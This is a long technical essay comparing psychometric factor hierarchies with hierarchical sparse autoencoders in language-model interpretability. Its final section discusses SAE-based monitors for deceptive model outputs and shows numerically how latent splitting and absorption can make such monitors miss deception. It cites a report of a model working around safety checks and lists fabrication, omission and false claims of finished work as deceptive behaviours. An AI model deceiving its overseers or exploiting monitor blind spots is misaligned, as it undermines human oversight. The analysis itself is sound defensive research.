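| Bifactor with three, four or five specific factors | 48 | 41.7%, 35.0% and 29.6% |
| Two-factor exploratory model; bifactor | 47 | 43.5%; 31.4% |
| Five correlated factors; bifactor without one of its specific factors | 42 | Roughly a quarter each |

The number of correlations that the specific factors cover explains the first row. Each specific factor can absorb whatever correlation the general factor leaves among its own items. Three specific factors with six, five and five items cover 35 of the 120 correlations, while four cover 24 and five cover 18. Researchers who choose the number of specific factors by comparing fit will therefore tend to favour fewer, even in random data.

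In the second comparison, the exploratory model was more flexible overall, as expected of a method with almost no theory behind it. Yet 6.8 percent of the matrices fell below the threshold only with the bifactor model. Bonifay and colleagues conclude that bifactor modelling may be closer to exploration than to theory testing.

These percentages describe only relative flexibility, because the threshold was arbitrary and lenient. For the 48-parameter models, it corresponds to an RMSEA above 0.2, whereas a good fit requires about 0.06 or less. By the standards of applied work, a bifactor model fits less than 40 percent of random data well. A very close fit to real symptoms still excludes most conceivable data, but it is much weaker evidence against a rival model that would also fit.

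Bonifay and colleagues were replying to Bader and Moshagen, who had defended bifactor models in 2022. Bader and Moshagen fitted common models to three million random matrices and concluded that the number of parameters explained the differences in flexibility. On this view, an index that corrects for that number, such as the RMSEA, can fairly compare a bifactor model with other models.

The critics object that this study never held the number of parameters equal, so it could not isolate the effect of their arrangement. It also used only matrices for which every model reached a solution, which meant discarding 33 percent of the matrices with nine variables and 78 percent of those with thirty. The defenders have a better case for restricting the matrices to positive correlations, which the critics did not do. Symptoms of mental disorder mostly correlate positively, so results for positive matrices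 are more useful to researchers in that field. The critics' third comparison also gives the defenders some support, because in it a bifactor variant was about as flexible as five correlated factors. The critics have shown that counting parameters is not enough in general. But they have not compared a standard bifactor model with a higher-order one at equal numbers of parameters, and many researchers have to choose between those two models.

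### Matryoshka sparse autoencoders

The Matryoshka SAE, the most widely studied hierarchical SAE, is named after Russian nesting dolls. It trains several dictionaries at once, each contained in the next. In the main experiment of *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, the five dictionaries consist of the first 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents.

The encoder computes all the activations once and keeps the largest. The decoder then produces five reconstructions of the same activation vector, each from one of the nested sets, or prefixes. The loss adds up the five errors:

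$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m} \Big\lVert x - b_d - \sum_{i \le m} f_i(x)\, d_i \Big\rVert_2^2$$

where $m$ runs over the five sizes. A small extra term keeps latents from going permanently inactive. The first 2,048 latents contribute to all five reconstructions and must do a reasonable job alone, while the last 34,816 contribute only to the largest.

This changes how absorption affects reconstruction error. Suppose a parent feature and a child feature are orthogonal and each have length one, with the parent's latent in the first prefix and the child's in the second. When both features are present and both latents activate, the first prefix misses only the child, so its squared error is 1. If the child's latent has absorbed the parent, the parent's latent does not activate, the first prefix reconstructs nothing, and its squared error is 2. An ordinary SAE does not have this added penalty. The penalty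 also disappears if both latents enter at the same prefix, because no reconstruction then uses one without the other.

In a synthetic test with 20 features arranged in a tree, a standard SAE absorbed parents into their children, while the Matryoshka SAE recovered the true features almost exactly. In the Gemma 2 2B experiment, which used 500 million tokens, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05 at an L0 of 40, compared with 0.49 for a BatchTopK dictionary. It needed one latent per first letter on average, while the BatchTopK dictionary needed three. Its drawbacks were modest, as it explained 70 percent of the variance instead of 72 and took about 50 percent longer to train.

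In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested the design on synthetic data with 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions. They placed 10,880 of the features in trees, where a child can occur only with its parent. Among five kinds of SAE with 4,096 latents, the Matryoshka design matched the true features best, although its reconstructions were poor. Its latents reached an F1 of about 0.88 at best as detectors of individual features, while supervised probes reached 0.97.

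Nested training does not establish which latents will reappear in another run. In *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Martin-Linares and Ling (2026) tried to find a lasting core of latents by training in seven cycles. After each cycle, they kept the smallest group of latents that accounted for 90 percent of the estimated effect on the language model's predictions, then started the next cycle with those latents' encoder directions frozen. They ended with 197 latents selected in both of the last two cycles. Because each cycle started with directions from the previous one, the latents' survival shows that they stayed useful, which is a weaker result than rediscovering them independently in separate runs.

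### Designs with explicit parents

A Matryoshka SAE orders its latents from broad to narrow but does not record which narrow latent belongs to which broad one. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) attaches a small SAE to every latent of an ordinary one. When the latent for dogs is active, its small SAE may activate one of 16 or 64 child latents, such as the one for corgis. If the dog latent is inactive, none of its children can activate. The reconstruction adds the parent's direction to a correction from the child, so "corgi" is represented as "dog" plus whatever distinguishes corgis from other dogs. This resembles the Schmid–Leiman form, in which an item combines a general part with a specific one, though nobody appears to have developed the parallel.

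This hierarchical SAE, or H-SAE, was trained on a billion activation vectors that Gemma 2 2B produced on Wikipedia articles in many languages. One parent latent responds to marriage, and its children respond to divorce, engagement and weddings. The design also reduced duplication across languages. Between translations of the same sentence, the eight most active latents differed by 7.8 on average, on a scale from 0 to 16, compared with 9.3 for a standard SAE.

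Tree SAE (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) allows more than two levels in the hierarchy and can change a latent's parent during training. Each latent below the top level has an assigned parent and is set to zero whenever that parent is inactive. The loss sums the errors of reconstructions from the first level, the first two levels, and so on, as in a Matryoshka SAE. Every few thousand steps, the training procedure reassigns children that have stopped activating to parents that are often active or reconstruct poorly.

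Cao and colleagues also showed why being active together is not enough to identify a parent latent. One latent in their dictionary activates on words about time, such as "today" and "morning". Another, which activates on "Republican" and "Democrat", was active only when the time latent was, so under the usual rule it counted as a child of the time latent. But the time latent's activations on those political words were weak and apparently accidental.

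They therefore added a second condition. They trained a probe to find the direction that best separates the child's tokens from other tokens, and required the parent's and child's decoder directions to both be among the five closest to it. Tree SAE produced many more pairs that met this condition than the other designs did. However, its training loss pushes pairs towards meeting the condition, and some of its assigned pairs still fail.

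*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) presents a fourth design, which uses an old algorithm called matching pursuit. The algorithm picks the latent that best matches the activation vector, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats the process on the remainder. This is meant to pick broad latents first and refinements later.

| Design | Tested on | Absorption and splitting | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
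| Matryoshka | Gemma 2 2B | About a tenth of the absorption and a third of the splitting of BatchTopK | Slightly worse |
| H-SAE | Gemma 2 2B | Less absorption than TopK, rising more slowly with size | Better than TopK, with up to twice as many active latents |
| Tree SAE | GPT-2 Small | Close to Matryoshka and better than TopK | Better than both, but with more inactive latents |
| Matching pursuit | GPT-2 Small, by Cao and colleagues | Worse than TopK | Best in that comparison |

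The H-SAE's advantage in reconstruction is hard to interpret because each of its 32 active parents can also have one active child, while the standard SAE is limited to 32 active latents in total.

Matching pursuit is the clearest counterpart to fitting propensity. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the same synthetic features into fewer dimensions, which increased the accidental overlap between their directions. The other designs then reconstructed the data less well, as expected, but matching pursuit reconstructed them better, even though its latents matched the true features less closely. Its more flexible encoder could use the accidental overlap to improve the fit. A hierarchical SAE's low reconstruction error may also come from using accidental overlap.

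### Found or imposed

Tree SAE and the H-SAE return parent and child features whatever the data contain, because their equations require them. Matryoshka training constrains the model less, but it can also create a parent feature that isn't in the data.

Suppose the data contain only two orthogonal features of length one, neither a special case of the other. Each occurs alone on 10 percent of tokens, and the two occur together on 5 percent. The first prefix has one latent, and the full dictionary has three, of which at most two can be active at once. If the first latent represents one feature, the prefix misses the other on 15 percent of tokens, for an average error of 0.15. If the latent points halfway between the features, the error is 0.5 on the 20 percent of tokens with one feature and zero on those with both, for an average of 0.10. The other two latents can supply the missing difference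 in either direction, so the full dictionary still reconstructs everything exactly.

The dictionary with the lower loss therefore has one broad latent and two narrow ones that are active only when the broad one is, even though the data had no hierarchy. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out that any dictionary with fewer latents than features can lower its loss by mixing features, and each prefix of a Matryoshka SAE is such a dictionary.

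The closest test on real representations comes from image models. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, trained six kinds of SAE on three models' internal representations of the same captioned images. For every design except the H-SAE, they built the hierarchy after training by linking latents that were usually active together. They then scored whether children were more specific than their parents and whether siblings were related, and compared the scores with those of randomly chosen latents and links.

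The H-SAE did badly. Its parent and child latents were active together, as its equations require, but the children were often more abstract than their parents or had no clear meaning. A plain TopK dictionary, trained without a hierarchy, did much better, with about a third of its latents fitting into a hierarchy with related siblings and more specific children. These results conflict with the coherent families that Muchane and colleagues found in text, though the data and settings differ. They also illustrated their design with examples in which the child latents were strongly active, so the typical family may be less coherent than the ones they showed.

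The depth of the hierarchy also varied with the SAE's design. On CLIP's image representations, a Matryoshka SAE that nests the number of active latents, instead of the dictionary size, had about 1,150 latents at the third level or deeper. The version that nests dictionary sizes had two, and plain TopK had 80. Because all three described the same representations, these depths cannot be properties of CLIP alone. They were still stable across random seeds, which is another case of a method consistently reproducing effects of its own design.

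Even the better designs showed what Grandien and colleagues call soft absorption, in which the parent stays active when its child is present, but its activation tends to weaken as the child's grows. The standard absorption rate doesn't measure this weakening, so even when the rate is low, a parent's activation may not reflect how strongly the general feature is present.

Comparing real links with random ones in the same dictionary does not show how many links a design would produce from data without a hierarchy. No published study appears to have trained these designs on such data and counted the false parents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the depth of their synthetic trees and found that Matryoshka SAEs still matched the true features best, but that score does not count false links. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses their standard data set to check whether common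 SAE scores track true quality, which is a different question. That data set includes 5,504 features outside any tree, so a first step would be to count how many of a trained dictionary's parent-child links involve them.

A fuller test would follow Bonifay and colleagues. A researcher would generate many flat data sets, with the same feature frequencies and correlations but no trees, train each hierarchical design on all of them, and count the pairs that pass as parent and child. Tree SAE and the H-SAE enforce shared activity, so their pairs would need a different criterion, which could be Cao and colleagues' condition on directions. If a design produced nearly as many pairs from flat data as from a language model, its pairs would not be evidence of hierarchy in the language model. The test is feasible, since a dictionary for the synthetic benchmark trains in 15 to 20 minutes on one Nvidia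 H100 processor. A hundred flat data sets would therefore take 25 to 33 hours for each design, plus the time to train the probes.

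## Which level counts as real

A hierarchy of units can fit the data well without showing which levels exist outside the analysis. Psychologists have argued about this for more than a century, and interpretability researchers now argue about latents in similar terms. Three kinds of evidence could settle it: whether a unit reappears in new data, whether it predicts something the analysis did not use, and whether changing it has the effects its description implies. A unit can do well on one of these and badly on another.

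### Positions in psychology

Many personality researchers treat the Big Five as the preferred level. In the 25-item questionnaire, five was the deepest level at which every component replicated, but the items were written to measure five traits. Ratings by other people are better evidence. *The seductive beauty of latent variable models* (Revelle, 2024) compares the self-reports of about 900 people with ratings by their peers. The two sources correlate 0.58 for emotional stability, 0.55 for conscientiousness, 0.49 for extraversion, 0.47 for agreeableness and 0.30 for openness, and no correlation between different traits exceeds 0.28. So the five traits reflect more than how people fill in questionnaires. But others have found that self-reports and peer ratings also agree on narrower traits, so this agreement does not single out the five-factor level. Revelle also cites work in which the five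 factors fail to replicate across cultures.

Goldberg's method suits a different position, that every level is a valid description. The largest project of this kind is the Hierarchical Taxonomy of Psychopathology (HiTOP), which aims to replace the categories in the American Psychiatric Association's Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders (DSM). Kotov, Krueger and colleagues (2017), in *The Hierarchical Taxonomy of Psychopathology (HiTOP)*, define its levels from narrow to broad. For example, fears of eating or writing in front of others belong to performance anxiety, which is part of social anxiety. Social anxiety is grouped with agoraphobia and specific phobias under fear, which belongs to a broad internalising spectrum. They call the system a set of testable hypotheses and want to avoid reification, the mistake of treating a summary as a thing. They argue for the change partly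 because the existing categories are unreliable. In field trials of the fifth edition, DSM-5, 40 percent of diagnoses did not meet even a relaxed standard for agreement between clinicians.

Forbes, Kotov and colleagues (2017), in *Delineating the joint hierarchical structure of clinical and personality disorders*, built a hierarchy of 24 disorders in 2,900 psychiatric outpatients in two ways, downward with a bass-ackwards analysis and upward with cluster analysis. Both gave seven spectra nested under three broader ones, with a single general dimension at the top. They advise researchers to look for the level of detail that best suits their purpose rather than the best number of factors. The agreement between the methods makes it unlikely that the seven spectra are an artifact of varimax rotation. It is weaker evidence for the top of the hierarchy, because a component analysis always has a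 largest component and cluster analysis normally keeps merging until one cluster is left. Both methods also used the same interviews, so any distortion in the interviews would affect both results.

In the broadest test of HiTOP, *Meta-analysis of structural evidence for the Hierarchical Taxonomy of Psychopathology (HiTOP) model*, Ringwald, Forbes and Wright (2023) combined correlations among 23 diagnoses from 35 studies with 120,596 participants. With all 23 diagnoses, they could extract at most four factors, and the fit was poor. After they removed bipolar disorder and dependent personality disorder, they obtained five factors close to HiTOP's spectra: internalising, detachment, thought disorder, antagonism and disinhibition. The comparative fit index was 0.92 and the RMSEA was 0.07, both just short of the usual standards.

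The study removed the diagnoses that caused problems, so it is a weaker test than the number of participants suggests. Bipolar disorder caused problems because only two studies had assessed it together with the personality disorders that define antagonism. The result still supports the five spectra for the remaining diagnoses, but leaves open where the two that were removed belong. The study also could not check whether the structure differs between patients and the general population. In *Psychometric properties of hierarchical psychiatric symptoms on the general population*, a hierarchy built from questionnaire items only partly matched HiTOP.

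### The general factor

Some psychologists give most weight to the top of the hierarchy. In 2014 Caspi and colleagues proposed a "p factor", a single dimension of psychopathology named by analogy with Spearman's general ability, *g*. Kotov and colleagues describe such a factor as the liability that all mental disorders share. In Ringwald and colleagues' data, every diagnosis loads above 0.30 on a single factor, and borderline, paranoid and schizotypal personality disorders load highest. Ringwald and colleagues also cite genetic influences and differences in brain structure that cut across diagnoses, which is better evidence because it doesn't come from the correlations among symptoms.

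The loadings prove little, since any set of variables that all correlate positively will produce a general factor. Revelle shows this with 19 body measurements from the US Air Force. Their hierarchy looks much like that of 16 ability questions, with a general factor of "bigness" at the top. The general factor accounts for 53 percent of the variance in the total score for the body measurements and 66 percent for the ability questions. Bigness summarizes the measurements rather than causing arms to be long, and *p* could likewise be a summary of the symptoms.

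Godfrey Thomson offered an alternative explanation for *g* in 1916. Suppose the mind has 100 independent processes, or "bonds", and each test draws on a random 50 of them. Any two tests then share 25 on average, so they correlate about 0.5. The tests would have a strong general factor even though no single process affects them all. Mental disorders could also have a general factor for this reason, if each had many causes and the causes overlapped. The good fit of models with a general factor doesn't show which explanation is right, because bifactor models readily fit random data.

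### Single symptoms and narrow traits

At the other end of the hierarchy, some researchers start from single symptoms. For *Reconstructing Psychopathology* (2025), Forbes led a survey of 14,762 people about the individual symptoms in DSM-5. According to the blog post *DSM Disorders Disappear in Statistical Clustering of Psychiatric Symptoms*, the survey presented its 680 items in random order so that symptoms of one disorder would not correlate just because they were listed together. The researchers accepted a cluster only if two clustering methods agreed on it, which produced 139 narrow syndromes and left 81 symptoms unclustered. For the broader levels, they looked for units that appeared in both the main sample of 11,762 and a hold-out sample of 3,000, and found 27 subfactors, eight spectra and one overall dimension. They called that dimension the "Big Everything" to discourage people from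 treating it as a real thing.

Major depression is not among the 139 syndromes. Its symptoms are spread over distress, sleep, eating and cognitive impairment, and two people can both meet its criteria while having mostly different syndromes. This is strong evidence against treating major depression as a single unit, but weaker evidence for the narrow syndromes that replaced it, since statements with similar wording will cluster in any sample. Forbes and her colleagues also caution that the finest levels may not appear when symptoms are measured in other ways.

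A better argument for narrow units comes from retesting. Revelle reports that nine impulsivity items correlate only 0.11 with each other on average, but that an item correlates 0.52 with itself several weeks later. If an item contained only a shared trait and noise, the second figure should be close to the first. If the shared part is perfectly stable, about 11 percent of an item's variance is shared, 41 percent is specific to the item but lasting, and 48 percent is noise. Factor analysis treats the 41 percent as error. Some of it may come from people remembering their earlier answers or reading a word in their own way, but ignoring it discards a large amount of stable difference between people.

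### Doubts that factors are causes

Revelle goes further and calls factors "convenient fictions", one way among several to organise a table of correlations. Network theorists such as Denny Borsboom propose instead that symptoms cause one another, so that poor sleep leads to fatigue and fatigue to poor concentration, without an underlying disorder that causes all three.

Correlations alone are often not enough to decide between the two accounts. Suppose four symptoms all correlate 0.4 with one another. A single factor with a loading of about 0.63 on each symptom reproduces every correlation, since 0.63 × 0.63 is about 0.4. So does a network with no factor, if every pair of symptoms is directly linked with a partial correlation of about 0.22 (the correlation that remains after controlling for the other two symptoms). The two methods also give similar results on real data. *A Network View on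 Psychiatric Disorders* found six clusters of closely connected symptoms in a mixed group of patients, and these matched principal components at a rate of 89 percent, so the results are as compatible with factors as with a network.

The accounts do predict different effects of treatment. If a factor causes all four symptoms, a treatment that acts only on sleep should leave the other three unchanged, whereas in the network account it should improve them too. But drugs and therapy rarely act on one symptom alone, so if concentration also improves, a psychologist cannot easily tell whether better sleep was the reason.

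### Broad and narrow measures as predictors

Psychologists can ask which level is more useful without settling which is real. In the 1950s, Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser borrowed the terms "bandwidth" and "fidelity" from communications engineering to address this question. A high-bandwidth test covers many things roughly, while a high-fidelity test covers one thing precisely. According to the bandwidth-fidelity principle, broad measures best predict broad outcomes, such as overall job performance, and narrow measures best predict narrow ones, such as arriving on time.

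Suppose two narrow traits correlate 0.5 with each other, and the broad measure is their sum. If an outcome correlates 0.30 with each trait, it correlates 0.35 with the sum, so the broad measure predicts it better than either trait alone. But if the outcome depends only on the first trait, it correlates 0.30 with that trait and 0.15 with the second, because the two traits overlap. Its correlation with the sum is then 0.26, so the broad measure predicts it worse than the first trait alone.

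The principle concerns single scores. A regression on both narrow traits can always match their sum in the sample used to fit it, because it can weight them equally. It may predict worse than the sum in new people, because the analyst has to estimate the extra weights. Comparisons between levels therefore need a second sample.

Revelle made such a comparison with 135 personality items. Seventy of them form scales for the Big Five, and all 135 form 27 narrow scales of five items each. Revelle estimated regression weights in 2,000 people and tested them in 2,000 others. The 27 scales predicted all eight outcomes better than the five did. The correlation rose from 0.40 to 0.46 for self-rated health, from 0.25 to 0.33 for exercise, from 0.19 to 0.29 for smoking, and from 0.28 to 0.40 for education, which doubled the variance explained from 8 to 16 percent. Revelle also chose the 20 single items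 that best predicted health and the 20 that best predicted exercise. These reached correlations of 0.43 and 0.33, close to those of the 27 scales, with 20 items instead of 135.

Some of these gains come from new content rather than a finer level of description. The narrow scales include 65 items that the Big Five scales leave out. Seven of the 20 best items for exercise are among those 65, including the top two, "Hang around doing nothing" and "Have a slow pace to my life". The larger set of scales divides the old content and adds new content, much as a larger dictionary does. Building the broad and narrow scales from the same items would be a fairer test of level alone.

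In older studies, no method was consistently better. In 1967 Hase and Goldberg found that scales built from factors, from theory or directly from the outcomes all predicted 13 outcomes about equally well. In 1972 Goldberg found that factor-based scales did better on outcomes that were easy to predict, while scales built for the outcome did better on hard ones. But they had only 76 people in each half of the sample. A correlation from so few people has a standard error of about 0.11, which is larger than most of the differences Revelle found.

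A measure can also predict well because it is not a single thing. For $k$ items that each correlate $r_y$ with an outcome and $r$ with one another, the correlation of their sum with the outcome is

$$\frac{k\,r_y}{\sqrt{k + k(k-1)\,r}} .$$

When items each correlate equally with an outcome, their sum predicts it better if the items have less in common. If ten items each correlate 0.2 with the outcome, their sum correlates 0.46 with it when the items correlate 0.1 with one another, but only 0.27 when they correlate 0.5. Revelle's example is ten items about stereotypically masculine and feminine activities, which form two nearly unrelated sets of five. Each set correlates between 0.5 and 0.6 with gender, and the sum of all ten items correlates 0.74, although a common factor accounts for only 15 percent of the variance in that sum.

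Predictive success cannot show that a unit is real, and in this case the best predictor is plainly a mixture. Borsboom and Mellenbergh argued in 2004 that a test is valid only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores, and that no correlation with an outcome can establish this. In 1957, Jane Loevinger had compared prediction without theory to knowing how long to boil an egg, which adds nothing to chemistry. Revelle replies that such practical knowledge is sometimes what one needs.

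### Positions on latents

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique (there is only one such set), complete (it leaves nothing out) and atomic (none of its members divides into smaller parts). Researchers have taken four positions on whether SAEs find such units.

The earliest view is that the most finely split latents are the true ones. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a large enough dictionary might recover the model's "true features". If so, a smaller dictionary merges features because it lacks room for them all. The base64 split supports this view because it revealed a real distinction.

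The opposing view is that many splits are composites of a smaller number of atomic features. Till argued for this view in *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?*, and Anders and colleagues found such composites in small artificial models (*Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, 2024). The meta-SAE that decomposed "Einstein" is some evidence for it in a real model. On this view, a larger dictionary describes the model less well in one respect, even as its reconstructions improve.

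A third group holds that the real unit is a subspace of several dimensions, and that latents are more or less arbitrary directions within it. In 2024, Engels and colleagues found a cluster of GPT-2 latents whose reconstructions of weekday names form a cycle. If the model stores the week as a circle, it has no definite number of weekday features, because the circle can be divided into four directions, seven, or any other number.

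Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary size gives canonical units, and that researchers should choose a size to suit the task. Their small dictionaries were incomplete, and the latents in their large ones were often not atomic. This is good evidence that training a bigger SAE is not enough to find canonical units. It does not show that the model has no such units, and Leask and colleagues say they are uncertain whether it does. They tested only two language models and no very large dictionaries.

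Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that L0 has a correct value, although researchers treat it as a free setting. An SAE with the wrong L0, they say, fails to separate the model's underlying features. If so, two dictionaries of different sizes may both be reasonable descriptions, while a third is wrong because its L0 is too low.

No one working on sparse dictionaries argues for an equivalent of psychology's general factor. A latent that was active on every input would go against the sparsity that SAEs are trained for, so the method is unlikely to find a top level even if the model has one.

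| Position | Replication | Prediction of labels from outside | What an intervention should show |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most finely split latents are the true ones | Mixed; larger dictionaries have more stable latents, but usually a smaller stable share | Should be best for narrow labels | The part of a latent that broader latents cannot explain affects the output |
| Splits are composites of atomic features | Meta-latents resemble a smaller dictionary's latents; agreement across seeds apparently untested | Should be best when a label matches one atomic feature | That part has no effect |
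| The subspace is the real unit | Favourable; unstable latents occupy much the same region in every run | Favourable for families such as weekdays | Moving within the subspace changes the output in an orderly way |
| No size is canonical | Fits the differences between runs and sizes | The best size should vary with the label | No single prediction |

### Construct validity for latents

In psychology, construct validity concerns whether a test measures the attribute it is named for. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) describes three accounts of it. Borsboom's causal account requires that the attribute exist and cause the scores. The inferential account, from Samuel Messick and Michael Kane, requires only that the evidence justify a particular use of the scores. In Cronbach and Paul Meehl's 1955 account, a construct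 gets its meaning from a network of expected relations to other constructs and to observations, and a measure is valid if it shows those relations.

Freiesleben prefers the network account for tests of abilities such as reasoning in language models, arguing that interpretability has so far found mechanisms mainly for narrow behaviours. The causal account is less demanding for latents than for reasoning, since a researcher can intervene on a latent's direction inside the model and observe the effect. The network account is also useful because it requires researchers to say in advance what a latent labelled "deception" should not respond to.

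The web page *Case Study*, from a project on the validity of interpretability claims, applies standards of this kind to latents and finds most of the evidence weak. Researchers usually label a latent from the texts on which it is most active, so those same texts cannot confirm the label. A real test would include near misses. For example, a deception latent should stay inactive on sarcasm and fiction, but according to the page, researchers seldom check this. Another of the page's standards is whether a different method finds the same units, as the peer ratings did for the Big Five. The page lists no such comparisons, but Chanin and colleagues made one when they compared first-letter latents with supervised probes. The comparison exposed absorption, a fault that repeated SAE training could have missed.

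The standard outside test for latents is sparse probing, which *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* describes. A researcher trains a classifier to recognise a concept, such as the language of a text or a person's profession, using only a few latents. High accuracy means that those latents are enough to identify the concept.

The bandwidth-fidelity principle should apply to this test, although this is only a proposal. If a parent latent is active on all French text, and three children divide that text equally into law, news and fiction, the parent detects French perfectly, while each child finds only a third of the cases and has an F1 of 0.5. The law child detects French law perfectly, but the parent has an F1 of 0.5 on that task because two thirds of its detections are wrong. A classifier that can use three latents can recover the broad label from the children, just as a regression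 can recover a broad trait from narrow ones, but the classifier needs enough labelled examples to find all three.

As in psychology, good prediction is not enough to show which level is real. Korznikov and colleagues found that random directions did nearly as well on single concepts as trained ones, so doing well on this test does not show which of the four positions is right.

### What interventions can settle

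Researchers studying a language model can change one thing at a time, which a psychologist treating insomnia cannot, so they can test whether the model uses the distinction behind a split. On a token where the base64 digit latent is active, they could subtract its contribution and add that of the letter latent at the same strength. This would keep the general content the two latents share and change only what distinguishes them. If the model's predictions stayed the same for every such swap, the split would reflect a distinction in the text that the model does not use at that point.

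A similar experiment could test the first two positions against each other. The meta-SAE leaves some of the variance in the large dictionary's directions unexplained, and that variance is either error or specific to the individual latents. A researcher could split the "Einstein" direction into the part that the meta-latents reconstruct and the remainder, then remove each separately. If only the reconstructed part affected the model's predictions about Einstein, the latent would be a composite. If the remainder also affected them, the model would have something specific to Einstein that the meta-latents miss. No published study appears to have done this across a dictionary.

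To test whether the weekday circle is the unit, a researcher could rotate the model's activation within the circle's plane by a seventh of a turn, or about 51 degrees. If the circle is the unit, this rotation should move the model's answer forward by one day from any starting day. Strengthening a single "Monday" latent could only push every answer towards Monday.

Steering a model with a latent does not prove that the latent is real. To steer, researchers add the latent's direction to the activations and check whether the output changes as its label suggests. In the best-known example, steering with a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge makes the model mention the bridge in answer to unrelated questions. *Case Study* reports that clear effects tend to appear at around five times a latent's typical activation, and that the output becomes incoherent at ten times or more.

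At such strengths, a latent can steer the model successfully just because its direction overlaps with the one the model uses. Suppose the model uses one direction for bridges, and a latent's direction has a cosine of only 0.3 with it. Adding the latent at ten times a normal activation moves the model's activations along the bridge direction by three times the normal amount. The output fills with bridges, although the latent mostly represents something else. For the same reason, a parent, each of its children and a composite that includes them may all steer the model towards the same topic, so steering cannot show which of them is the unit.

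Even an experiment at normal strength can mislead. Suppose one number in an activation vector is 1 in French text and 0 otherwise, but has no effect on later layers. A second number is 0 in all ordinary text, but changing it would affect later layers. A latent that points halfway between these two directions has an activation of 0.71 on French text, so it detects French. Removing its contribution turns (1, 0) into (0.5, −0.5), which changes the second number and so the output. The latent passes both tests, yet the model never uses it. Changing the two numbers separately would reveal the mistake. An SAE is unlikely to learn this direction, since the second number never varies in its training data, but a method that searches for directions with strong effects might well find it.

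The opposite error is also possible. Because of absorption, removing the "starts with S" latent would have no effect on "short", and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the model does not use that word's first letter.

*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) therefore combines tests of whether latents are necessary for a task, whether they are sufficient for it, whether researchers can use them to edit the model's behaviour, and whether their descriptions match their causal role. Evaluations should also test selectivity. If steering with a deception latent also makes the model less fluent or less accurate about facts, the added deception may be a side effect of general disruption.

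A set of latents could pass all these tests and still leave the level undecided. If the model uses the directions $c_1$ and $c_2$ of two children, it also uses their average and their difference, since

$$c_1 = \frac{c_1 + c_2}{2} + \frac{c_1 - c_2}{2}, \qquad c_2 = \frac{c_1 + c_2}{2} - \frac{c_1 - c_2}{2} .$$

A researcher can use a parent and a contrast to make any change that they can make with the two children. Only the later layers could give a reason to prefer one description, for instance if a neuron there applied a cut-off to $c_1$ alone. Where those layers treat all directions in the plane alike, choosing between one broad unit with a refinement and two narrow units is like choosing between two rotations of the same factors.

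## Choosing a dictionary size for safety monitoring

A developer can choose a dictionary for a practical task, such as safety monitoring, without settling which level of detail is real. To monitor a deployed language model, the developer runs an SAE on its activations, watches a few latents related to a behaviour such as deception, and sends a response to a reviewer when any of them is active. The monitor has to catch most of the bad responses, and because these are rare, it can flag only a tiny share of the good ones.

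### One broad latent or several narrow ones

Suppose a model gives 1,000,000 responses and 100 of them are deceptive. Problems this rare do occur. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that internal monitoring caught the model working around safety checks in fewer than 0.01 percent of completions, or fewer than 100 in a million.

In a small dictionary, one broad latent is active on 80 of the deceptive responses and on about 1,000 honest ones. In a larger dictionary, this latent splits into a parent, which is the latent closest to the original in direction, and four children. The parent is active on only 30 deceptive responses and the children on 15 each, with no overlap. Each of the five latents adds about 200 false alarms.

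| Latents watched | Deceptive responses caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad latent, small dictionary | 80 | 1,000 | 7.4% |
| Parent alone, larger dictionary | 30 | 200 | 13.0% |
| Parent and two children | 60 | 600 | 9.1% |
| Parent and all four children | 90 | 1,000 | 8.3% |

The larger dictionary gives either the best monitor or the worst, depending on how many of the children the developer finds. Absorption could produce this pattern, because the parent doesn't activate where a child activates in its place. A developer who moved to the larger dictionary and kept only the closest match would lose 50 of the 80 detections. The share of flags that were correct would also rise, so the reviewers might think the monitor had improved.

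The totals also don't show which responses the monitor misses. Suppose there are 25 cases of each of four kinds of deception, and each child responds to one kind.

| Latents watched | Fabrication | Omission | Exaggeration | False claims of finished work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad latent, small dictionary | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Parent alone | 8 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Parent and the first two children | 23 | 23 | 7 | 7 |
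| Parent and all four children | 23 | 23 | 22 | 22 |

With two children, the monitor catches 60 percent of deceptive responses overall. It catches 92 percent of fabrications and omissions but 28 percent of the rest. If the model later began to exaggerate more and fabricate less, the overall figure would fall even though no latent had changed.

The false alarms add up to 1,000 only if the five latents are active on different honest responses. If they were all active on the same 200, watching all five would produce 200 false alarms, the same as watching one. The developer therefore has to count false alarms for all the watched latents together.

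At 1,000 false alarms each, the five latents catch 90 cases and the broad latent catches 80, but this difference could be due to chance. If the two monitors miss cases independently, the five latents catch 18 cases that the broad latent misses, and the broad latent catches 8 that the five latents miss. Two equally good monitors would differ by at least this much about 8 percent of the time.

### Latents compared with linear probes

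The obvious alternative is a linear probe, which is trained on labelled examples to flag a response when a weighted sum of the model's activations passes a threshold. A latent in a ReLU or JumpReLU dictionary also activates when a weighted sum passes a threshold. But the probe is trained to detect the behaviour, while the latent is trained to help reconstruct activations in general, so given enough representative examples, the probe should do at least as well as any single latent. A latent could still do better when examples are few or unlike later cases.

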